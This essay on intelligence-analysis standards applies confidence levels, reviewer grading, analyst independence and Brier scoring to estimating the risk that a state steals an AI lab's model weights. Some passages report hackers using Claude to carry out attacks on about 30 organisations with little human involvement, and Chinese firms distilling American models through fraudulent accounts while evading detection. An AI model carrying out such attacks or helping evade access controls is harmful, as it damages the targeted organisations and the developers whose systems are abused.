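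The rule that probability and confidence go in separate sentences was an earlier attempt to fix the problem. In 2013, after senior readers complained that the statements confused them, a deputy director of national intelligence told the writers of national estimates and the president's daily brief to keep the two apart. ODNI put the rule into the 2015 directive, ICD 203, but agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence in December 2018. The university's researchers thought it was time to consider refining or replacing the confidence levels, which ICD 203 still does not define.

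ODNI has defined the levels elsewhere, in explanatory text that *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reprints. Moderate confidence generally means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher level. Low confidence can mean that the information is too fragmented or poorly corroborated to support solid conclusions. Either description could fit the security firm's report on Lab A.

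Some assessments give a confidence level but no probability. In their 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that the country would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton considers whether "high confidence" could describe how sure the analysts felt, how likely the judgment was to be true, or how large the margin of error was. The third reading seems closest to the official explanation, but a margin of error makes no sense without a probability to apply it to.

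Assessments of the origin of COVID-19 show how hard confidence levels are to compare across agencies. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy later came to favour the laboratory explanation with low confidence, as did the CIA in January 2025. A reader can't tell whether one moderate-confidence judgment should outweigh several low-confidence ones, especially if the agencies use different criteria. The levels also don't show how probable each agency considered its preferred explanation. One agency could put a laboratory origin at 51 per cent and another at 75, and both could call it "more likely" with low confidence.

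### The review of the 2016 election judgment

A one-level difference in confidence also became a public dispute. In December 2016 the agencies judged that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win that year's election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

In May 2025 CIA director John Ratcliffe told the agency's analysts to review how the agencies had reached their conclusions, according to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). The reviewers decided that moderate confidence would have been right, New India Abroad's *CIA review finds flaws* reported. They did not dispute the conclusion or the quality of the highly classified CIA report behind it.

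Critics objected to how Ratcliffe used the review. He wrote on X that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". The Japan Times noted that he omitted the reviewers' support for the original conclusion, and that they had called the assessment as a whole "defensible". DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history and pointed out that the review focused on one sentence. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* quotes the reviewers' praise for the assessment's "strong adherence to tradecraft standards". Ratcliffe had been a vocal Trump supporter in Congress (Stars and Stripes, 2025), which gave people a reason to doubt his motives.

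These are good objections to Ratcliffe's account of the review, but they don't show that the reviewers were wrong about the confidence level. If little else corroborated the classified report, "moderate" fits ODNI's explanatory text better than "high". The directive has no test that could settle which level was right, and readers can't learn from either level how probable the agencies thought it was that Putin wanted Trump to win.

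### How readers interpret confidence

Better definitions may not be enough, because readers confuse confidence with probability. Lower confidence should widen the range of probabilities a reader considers without moving the middle of that range. Irwin and Mandel found that confidence terms shifted people's estimates up or down more than they changed the width of their ranges. Both intelligence analysts and non-experts confused the two. A board that reads "low confidence" beside a 40 per cent chance of theft may therefore act as if the chance were lower.

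*Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) tested whether a different format would help readers interpret probability and confidence. Participants read about three military operations overseas, estimated the probabilities the analysts had in mind, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw numerical ranges that varied with the level of confidence. In the first two experiments, with 275 and 796 people, numerical ranges helped readers understand the probability terms, but no format led them to interpret confidence correctly. In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and people's approval of the operation then matched the confidence level more closely.

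People act on confidence statements even when they also have numbers. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) found this with simple forecasts, and *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) found it again with charts of wind speed. In the first of the 2026 paper's three experiments, participants played an electricity grid operator who had to cut the power if strong winds might start a fire. They earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents for each shutdown, and lost 10 cents if they left the power on in dangerous wind. Cutting the power was therefore the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35 per cent.

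Adding a note that the forecasters had low or high confidence changed people's decisions. The note did not help them predict the wind, because the researchers had set the outcomes to match the probabilities in the charts. Participants may not have realised this, and outside the experiment a forecaster's doubts are often informative. But the result suggests that a careless "low confidence" label could change how an AI lab responds to a threat without giving it any useful information.

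### Splitting confidence into three parts

Duke's explanations of the uncertainty resemble what Friedman and Zeckhauser propose in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. They would replace the single level with three statements:

- *Reliability of the available evidence*: how far the judgment rests on facts about the case, as opposed to what the analyst already believed.
- *Range of reasonable opinion*: how widely informed people could differ about the right probability.
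- *Responsiveness to new information*: how much the estimate could change with the time and money available for more work.

In principle, the range of reasonable opinion, reliability and responsiveness can each be expressed as a number. If an analyst gives a weight to every probability that might be the right one to draw from the evidence, the spread of those weights is the range of reasonable opinion. Reliability depends on how different the weights would be if the analyst had started with no opinion, and responsiveness depends on how far the estimate might move by some future date.

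The three often, but not always, go together. Climate scientists can run rigorous simulations and still disagree because their models differ, so their evidence is reliable but the range of opinion is wide. People with strong prior beliefs may all agree on a probability even with little evidence.

This helps with a case that researchers at the National Intelligence University called nonsensical, in which analysts write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but that they have low confidence in the judgment. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush something very similar about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. He was virtually certain that it belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment low confidence because the CIA could not find the other parts of such a programme, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel. By low confidence he meant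 that the evidence was thin.

The researchers' objection does apply to the range of opinion. If an analyst's overall estimate is 97 per cent, the chance that the right figure is 50 per cent or lower can be at most 6 per cent, because a higher chance would pull the average below 97. An extreme probability therefore limits how wide the range can be, but it doesn't require reliable evidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their proposal on 223 national security professionals at the National War College. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel. The descriptions gave a probability, such as a 60 or 75 per cent chance that the hostages were in a certain compound, and a short statement on each of the three parts. All three statements affected people's views of the proposals. This table shows average support for gathering more information before acting,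 on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | More study could change the estimate | More study would change little |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.2 | 4.3 |

People wanted to wait when more study could help, whether or not the analysts disagreed, but disagreement still made them hesitate when more study would change little. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as sensible caution, but a delay is hard to justify if nobody expects to learn anything from it.

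In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave the same rating to all three only 17 per cent of the time. When asked about Hillary Clinton's chances in 2016, for example, they tended to say that there was plenty of reliable evidence and that they were unlikely to change their minds, but also that there was a lot of room for reasonable disagreement. People without training can evidently distinguish the three ideas, though the experiment didn't test whether their ratings were well founded.

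### The estimates on Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team searching for him said 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. Most people said about 80, and a team told to question the evidence said 30 or 40. Obama complained that the range of estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on 50 per cent.

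In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the advisers should have combined their views into one figure. If estimates of 40 and 80 per cent are equally credible, the only consistent answer is 60, because any other figure gives one estimate more weight than the other. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69 per cent, well above Obama's conclusion.

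But a single figure would have hidden why the estimates differed. When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the failure over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. He and the team leader had seen the same intelligence but disagreed about how far to trust it. A report could give the average first and then explain the disagreement.

Responsiveness mattered most for the timing of the raid. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence because it might have settled whether bin Laden was in the compound. By the spring the agencies had tried every practical method, and the longer Obama waited, the more likely bin Laden was to notice the surveillance and leave. In Syria, by contrast, analysts believed the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so Bush had time to wait and did not attack it. Bin Laden turned out to be in the compound, but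 a single outcome can't show whether 60 or 95 per cent was the better estimate.

### Two estimates of 30 per cent

Suppose that Lab A's board receives an estimate of a 30 per cent chance of theft over the next year. A theft would cost the lab $200 million, and a $50 million upgrade would prevent it. The upgrade is therefore worth buying if the chance of theft is above 25 per cent. The lab could also spend $1 million on a two-month attack exercise before it decides. The estimate might be either of these:

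| | Well-founded 30% | Guessed 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Three years of attack exercises at Lab A, and intercepted orders | An analyst's impression of AI labs in general |
| Range of opinion | 25–35% | 5–55% |
| Responsiveness | The exercise would move it by two points at most | The exercise would move it to 5% or 55%, with equal probability |

Assume that the risk is spread evenly over the year, and that the lab would still want the upgrade after a theft, to protect its next model. The average costs are then:

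| | Do nothing | Buy now | Run the exercise, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded 30% | $60 million | $50 million | $61 million |
| Guessed 30% | $60 million | $50 million | $40 million |

With the well-founded estimate, the exercise can't change the decision, because even 28 per cent is above the threshold. The lab should buy the upgrade now, since running the exercise first would cost $1 million, plus an average of $10 million in losses from two more months of exposure to theft.

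With the guess, the exercise has an even chance of showing that the risk is only 5 per cent, in which case the lab would skip the upgrade and accept an average loss of $10 million. Otherwise the exercise would show a risk of 55 per cent, and the lab would lose an average of about $18 million during the delay and then pay $50 million for the upgrade. The two outcomes average about $39 million, or $40 million including the cost of the exercise, so the lab should wait for the result.

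A six-month exercise would reverse this, because waiting would cost an average of about $58 million. The lab should then buy the upgrade at once, even though the estimate is a guess. The same is true if no exercise could improve the guess, so it would be a mistake for the board to postpone the purchase simply because the evidence is weak.

Reliability matters more when a decision could hurt someone. If the upgrade is unnecessary, the lab has wasted money. But suspending an engineer over a 30 per cent suspicion of spying may harm an innocent person, so the lab should have specific evidence first. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same point about public policy, where many people think it wrong to cause harm without concrete justification.

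The range of opinion matters when attackers can try repeatedly. For a single attempt, an equal chance that the right figure is 5 or 55 per cent amounts to a 30 per cent chance of theft. Over many attempts, uncertainty about the strength of the defences lowers the total chance of theft, which is why it fell from 80 to 53 per cent in the earlier example of ten attempts.

For the actual estimate of 40 per cent, the analyst could replace "our confidence is low" with this:

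> The evidence that a state is planning an attack comes from one security firm. Informed analysts could reasonably put the chance of theft anywhere from 15 to 60 per cent. By 30 June 2027, further investigation of the break-in at Lab A's supplier could raise our estimate to 60 per cent or lower it to 20.

The last sentence also lets the analyst check the estimate for consistency. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an analyst's present estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates the analyst expects to hold later. If 60 and 20 per cent are the only two possible results and are equally likely, their average is 40 per cent, which matches the present estimate. But if the analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the investigation will confirm the firm's conclusion, the average is 52 per cent, and the analyst should raise the estimate now.

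## Reviewing an assessment against the standards

An analyst can follow every rule in ICD 203 and still write a weak assessment, and will have trouble seeing its weaknesses. Intelligence agencies therefore have other people grade finished reports. Anyone can grade the published judgments about AI labs in much the same way.

### How the agencies grade reports

ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group grades a sample of each agency's reports. Its reviewers use a rating scale with one criterion for each of the nine tradecraft standards. For most criteria, they choose between poor, fair, good and excellent, and the scale lists what each grade requires. According to *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019), ODNI does not appear to have published the scale, so outsiders know it mainly through researchers who have worked with it. Agency heads must also run their own review programmes.

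The accuracy criterion has its own grades: "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". Reviewers usually can't know whether a forecast will come true, so they grade how plainly the analyst committed to it. "A foreign state will steal Lab A's weights in 2027" could get the top grade, "unconditioned", and turn out to be wrong. "Theft is likely if Lab A opens its new data centre before securing it" would get the lower grade of "conditioned", although Lab A might find it more useful.

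Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of the standards, said that data on thousands of reports showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ask what was getting better. Higher grades could mean that analysts reason better, or that they have learned what the reviewers look for. The grades also mean little unless different reviewers would grade the same report similarly, and no one had published a test of whether they would.

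### How far reviewers agree

Marcoci and colleagues gave a slightly simplified version of the scale to 41 postgraduate students in London, who knew how to mark essays but had no background in intelligence. Three students graded each of 27 reports on invented intelligence puzzles. They used eight of the nine criteria, omitting the one that requires comparing a judgment with earlier assessments, because the puzzles had none.

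The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. The value for the average of three students' scores was only 0.29. Two students grading the same report differed by an average of 5.4 points, on a scale of eight criteria worth up to three points each. When the researchers gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to presentation, agreement fell to zero.

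In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on grades for a practice report. Agreement then rose to 0.61, but this result comes from only ten reports, and the margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89. The design may also have inflated the result, because the members of each practice group went on to grade the same report. If some groups became strict during practice and others lenient, the scores for each report would be similar, and the intraclass correlation would count that as agreement about the reports.

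A larger study avoids this problem. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities grade the same 64 reports over four days, after two hours of training together. The researchers then calculated how reliable the average score would be for panels of different sizes:

| Reviewers per report | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
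| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging helps because one reviewer's harshness tends to cancel another's generosity. If r is the agreement for a single reviewer, a standard formula predicts the agreement for the average of k reviewers:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.366, this gives 0.63 for three reviewers and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured values. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three reviewers, but three barely reach the "good" range, and it takes six to reach "excellent".

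Reliability can also improve without adding reviewers. Reviewers disagreed so much about whether a report used visual information well that dropping this criterion raised the reliability of three reviewers' ratings from 0.61 to 0.76.

Some reviewers also complained that the scale rewarded the presence of a feature regardless of its quality, so a report gained marks for separating its assumptions under a heading even if it did so badly. One pointed out that an analyst who gave a probability without any explanation could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. Another found that a report could score highly without answering the question. Analysts who know this have a reason to write cautiously and use many headings.

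Professional reviewers might agree more than these did because they have years of practice, or they might agree less because real reports are harder to judge than puzzles that come with all the facts. Agreement also doesn't show that the scale measures good reasoning, since three reviewers can share the same mistaken idea of what good reasoning is. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that influential insiders shaped the agencies' methods without testing them.

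Lab A can apply this lesson with little effort. The lab learns little if only one colleague reads and approves the draft on weight theft. Three colleagues should grade it separately and then compare notes, starting with the criteria on which they differ most.

### The ombuds and political independence

Graders see only the finished text, so they can easily miss pressure on the analyst who wrote it. ODNI forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy. An analyst who thinks someone has broken this rule can go to ODNI's ombuds or to the person each agency must appoint for a similar purpose.

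The pressure can come from analysts as well as from above. In January 2021 the ombuds, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the agencies' work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that senior officials had toned down judgments about Russia, and that some China analysts had been reluctant to put forward their judgments because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies towards China.

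A dispute in 2025 tested the rule more severely. In March President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, asserting that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. In April the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States, although FBI analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped its members migrate.

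Emails later made public show that Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for rewrites so that the document could not be used against her or the president. The council kept its main conclusion. In May Gabbard removed the council's acting chair and his deputy, which her office described as part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence.

Each side therefore accused the other of the same offence. Officials may ask analysts to reconsider a judgment, and the FBI's partial dissent suggests that the evidence left some room for argument. But Kent's stated reason was the document's political effect, not a flaw in its reasoning, and the standard rules out that reason. It is harder to prove that the two officials lost their posts because of the judgment. The case also shows a limit of the ombuds, who works in the DNI's own office. An analyst with a complaint about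 the DNI's staff may not trust anyone there to handle it.

AI labs face similar pressure, mostly for commercial reasons. A high estimate of the chance of theft might alarm investors, and a low one might weaken the case for government help. Labs are now recruiting people who know the agencies' rules. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former analysts can keep their habits at a lab, but they no longer have the agencies' ombuds to go to when they are pressured.

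Lab A could copy part of the arrangement. Its threat analysts could report to a board committee instead of the executives who deal with investors and lobby the government. The analysts could keep every draft and record who asked for each change and the reason given. A think tank relies more on outside peer review and on disclosing who paid for the work. Neither protects much if the reviewers depend on the same few labs for access or money.

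### Official assessments of AI and cyber threats

Public official assessments contain little about the theft of model weights. In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, which presents the view of the whole intelligence community, ODNI calls China the most capable US competitor in AI and judges that it aims to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. ODNI also calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to government, private and infrastructure networks. Neither the AI pages nor the cyber pages mention theft from AI labs. A reader could conclude from these two judgments that China will try to steal weights, but that would be the reader's own inference.

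Much of the wording is also so safe that checking it would reveal little. ODNI writes that hackers from four hostile countries and criminal groups "almost certainly will continue malicious cyber activities", which would probably be true in any year. These pages contain probability terms, but no confidence levels or description of sources. The agencies offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, which solves the problem for Congress but not for a lab whose staff have no clearances.

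The passage most useful to a lab concerns North Korea, whose IT workers use false credentials to get jobs at foreign companies. ODNI warns that this growing use of insiders threatens even targets with stronger defences. Lab A could respond by checking the identities of its remote staff.

The UK's NCSC was more specific in its May 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. Using the terms of the Probability Yardstick, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by then if defences failed to keep pace. Stating that condition is good practice because readers who expect better defences can lower the estimate. But the NCSC focused mainly on AI as a tool for attackers and on attacks against organisations that use AI, and did not estimate the chance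 that someone would steal a developer's weights.

The forecast has a deadline, but no one can check it without a definition of "fully automated". In September 2025 hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to the SANS Institute, an Anthropic witness told Congress that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while human operators chose the targets and stepped in four to six times. Readers could disagree about whether that counts as fully automated.

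A later statement was more alarming and even harder to check. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Gizmodo took this to mean catastrophes in *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*, but it could also mean new abilities for attackers or a deadline for defenders. The agency heads wanted companies to act quickly, and a vague warning may be enough for that, but an analyst can't use it in an estimate.

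### The accusations of distillation

The most detailed official document is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, is not part of the intelligence community. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

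The accusations are relevant to the question about Lab A because a state has less reason to steal weights if its companies can get most of what they want by distillation.

The accusations include companies, models and periods, which makes them easier to check than most official statements, but some of these details don't hold up. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but in that case the period is wrong. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and use, so distilling it would hardly count as getting around access controls. These may be minor editing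 errors, but a careful reviewer should have caught them, and they make it harder to trust the details that outsiders can't check.

The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work, but they present this judgment as a finding. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the agencies cite for its training cost, says the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. A small amount of very good data can still matter a lot in the later stages of training, so the agencies may be right, but the volume alone doesn't show it. They would need to compare a model's performance with and without the distilled data, or find company documents that describe how much the work depended on it.

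In their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the agencies also don't explain how they know who sent the queries. One possible source is the labs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies earlier in the year, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which are all among the six companies in the advisory. The advisory is strong independent support for those accusations if the agencies also had intercepted messages, but if they relied only on the labs' logs, it repeats the accusations without confirming them. One sentence on sources would have told readers which was the case.

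The judgment about the Chinese government is the only one with a probability term. "Likely" would mean 55 to 80 per cent under ICD 203, but the agencies don't refer to that scale, give a confidence level or define "awareness". PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy had already dismissed similar accusations in a White House memo as "pure slander", so the government knew by April 2026 what Americans were alleging. It matters more whether officials knew before that, and whether they approved of the campaigns, paid for them or simply didn't object.

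Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers on distilling models and on avoiding detection while doing so. Researchers linked to the army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of the work on avoiding detection. This makes it more plausible that officials understood and valued the technique, but it is weak evidence of whether they knew what six particular companies were doing.

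There is also a commercial explanation. A commentary in Interconnect, written after Anthropic had accused three of the companies, argues that all three lack good data. They are independent labs, whereas rivals inside large technology companies can learn from those companies' user data. On this view, a company would distil American models whatever the government thought. The later accusation against Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, doesn't fit this pattern well. The agencies mention commercial motives, such as lower costs and faster development, but don't weigh them as an alternative to a state-backed effort.

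Chinese critics have mostly attacked the motives behind the accusations. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Washington is extending its old complaints about stolen intellectual property to prepare for new export controls and sanctions, and notes that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue around the world. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) called the advisory's accusations sweeping. A political motive is a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't make the accusations false. The errors in the advisory's dates are a better argument against it than its motive.

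### Anthropic's attributions

Anthropic has published accusations of both kinds, and it has better access than almost anyone because the activity passed through its own service. In November 2025 it said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the attacks on about 30 organisations. The Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* left out the confidence level and described the campaign as "believed to be" the work of such a group, which could mean anything from a strong case to a hunch.

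Anthropic's evidence is hard to examine. Security firms normally publish technical traces, such as the internet addresses attackers used, so that other companies can search their own networks for them. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* quotes a researcher's complaint that the company released none, and that nobody outside it could confirm either the attribution or how much of the work the model did. The testimony to Congress gave more detail about how the attack worked, but it also came from Anthropic, so it didn't resolve the complaint. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the traces, such as victims' privacy. It could still have named the types of evidence that pointed to a state and explained why they didn't point to criminals.

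Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 was more concrete. According to a summary in ziyunli's *AI-assisted annotations*, the company blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It again expressed high confidence, and this time it listed the types of evidence, including IP addresses and request metadata.

The count of exchanges may well be exact, but it doesn't show who made them. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers who pass on requests from China and hide where they came from. A reseller's accounts could carry traffic from several AI companies and from ordinary programmers who want to use Claude. Anthropic would need to separate these before it attributed the traffic to one company. It may have done so, but a reader can't tell from "high confidence" how many of the 16 million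 exchanges it would attribute with that confidence.

### The security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

The judgments most relevant to weight theft became public indirectly, through a Financial Times report on 4 December 2026 about security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's five-level scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives a detailed summary. Two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below SL3, which should stop criminal gangs but not skilled state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not verify the report.

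The rating changed slightly as other outlets repeated it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, described both companies as below SL3 rather than "at or below" it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) separated the labs' rating from the warning that their systems were "highly vulnerable". This is useful because RAND defines the levels but not "highly vulnerable", which a reader might take to mean anything from a 30 to a 95 per cent chance of theft.

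Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't see most of a lab's defences or weaknesses. The lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low.

Anthropic's statements also support a low rating. According to Faisal, the company wrote in an August risk report that security for its more capable models was not good enough. It said its current safeguards were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain new zero-days, and that no other frontier developer could stop them either. Since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, this fits a rating at or just below that level, depending on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated". A company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses to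 customers, although it might if it wanted government help. Anthropic's statements are better evidence than the two unnamed sources because readers know who made them and can hold the company to them.

Another outside assessment, attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had reached a similar view earlier in 2026. It put frontier labs at roughly SL3 and cited a series of lapses. In April, for example, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is much easier than copying its weights, so the incident is stronger evidence about Anthropic's control over its contractors than about the chance of theft.

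Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more. She may be right, but such a recommendation needs an estimate of how far additional spending would reduce the chance of theft, and the published accounts of the reviews don't contain one.

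### The documents compared

This table adds RAND's 2024 study, whose scores for attack methods are based on 32 interviews and published cases. The ODNI entries cover only the pages on AI and cyber threats.

| Document | Is the question checkable? | Are sources described? | Is a probability given? | Is confidence separate? | Are alternatives weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, March 2026 | Rarely | No | Yes, in words | No | No |
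| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Partly: names, models and dates | Not for the main accusations | Only for government awareness | No | No |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Partly: a deadline but loose terms | No | Yes, in words | No | Partly: states a condition about defences |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Partly: only with Anthropic's data | Barely | No | Confidence only | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Partly: only with Anthropic's data | Types of evidence only | No | Confidence only | No |
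| Security reviews, as reported by Faisal | Partly: the scale is public, the reviews are not | Two unnamed people | No | No | No |
| RAND, 2024 | Partly: defined scores, but for a typical company | Yes, without names | Yes, in five bands | Partly: notes where experts disagreed | Partly |

Another reader might well fill in some of these cells differently, since individual reviewers agree so little, but the general pattern would probably stay the same. None of the seven gives both a probability and a separate confidence level for the same judgment, and none estimates the chance that a state will copy a particular lab's weights within a stated period.

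The agencies that have to follow ICD 203 do no better here than the organisations that don't. This is partly because they remove sources before publication, and an advisory meant to make companies act may not count as an analytic product. But the agencies could have defined "awareness", corrected the dates and weighed the commercial explanation against state backing without revealing anything secret.

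A version of their judgment about the Chinese government that met the standards would be only a few sentences longer. The details here are invented:

> Chinese officials are likely (55–80 per cent) to have known before February 2026 that at least one of the six companies was distilling American models without permission. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because it rests on two independent sources, neither of whom attended the meetings they described. We have no evidence that officials ordered or paid for the work. The companies may have acted on their own because they lacked good training data, in which case we would expect them to have hidden the campaigns from regulators as well.

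The date matters because Anthropic made its accusation publicly that month, after which anyone could have known. An analyst can also use the last sentence to decide what to look for next. Evidence that the companies had reported the campaigns to a ministry would make the commercial explanation less convincing and give an analyst working on Lab A a reason to reconsider how far the state is involved in acquiring American models.

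## Scoring judgments after the event

ODNI's reviewers grade how an analyst argues, usually before anyone can know whether the conclusion is right. Scoring the conclusion requires a clear question, a stated probability and a known outcome. Few published intelligence forecasts have all three, and whether an AI model's weights were stolen may stay secret for years.

### The Brier score and calibration

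The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For each forecast, subtract the outcome from the stated probability and square the result. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability and o is the outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

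Suppose that the analyst studying Lab A makes five forecasts for the first half of 2027:

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI lab discloses a break-in | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The outside team gets the dummy file out of Lab A | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| A government agency blames a foreign service for the break-in at the supplier | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
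| Lab A reaches SL4 | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| A rival's model leaks online | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squares sum to 0.56, so the Brier score is 0.56 ÷ 5, or 0.112. The third forecast accounts for almost two thirds of the total because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

Squaring the error also rewards honesty, because analysts get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an analyst believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 50 per cent gives 0.25 and saying 100 per cent gives 0.30. Some studies instead use the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. On that measure, saying 70 per cent gives an expected error of 0.42, while saying 100 per cent gives 0.30.

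*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an analyst gives 20 events a 70 per cent chance each, about 14 of them should happen. The five forecasts above can't show whether the analyst is well calibrated, because each probability appears only once. Even 20 forecasts are a small sample, because a perfectly calibrated analyst would still have a greater than one-in-five chance of seeing 11 or fewer of the events happen, or 17 or more.

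To be useful, forecasts need both calibration and *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. An analyst who said 40 per cent for all five events would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five happened, but would score 0.24, and Lab A couldn't use the forecasts to decide which events to prepare for.

### Good reports with wrong answers

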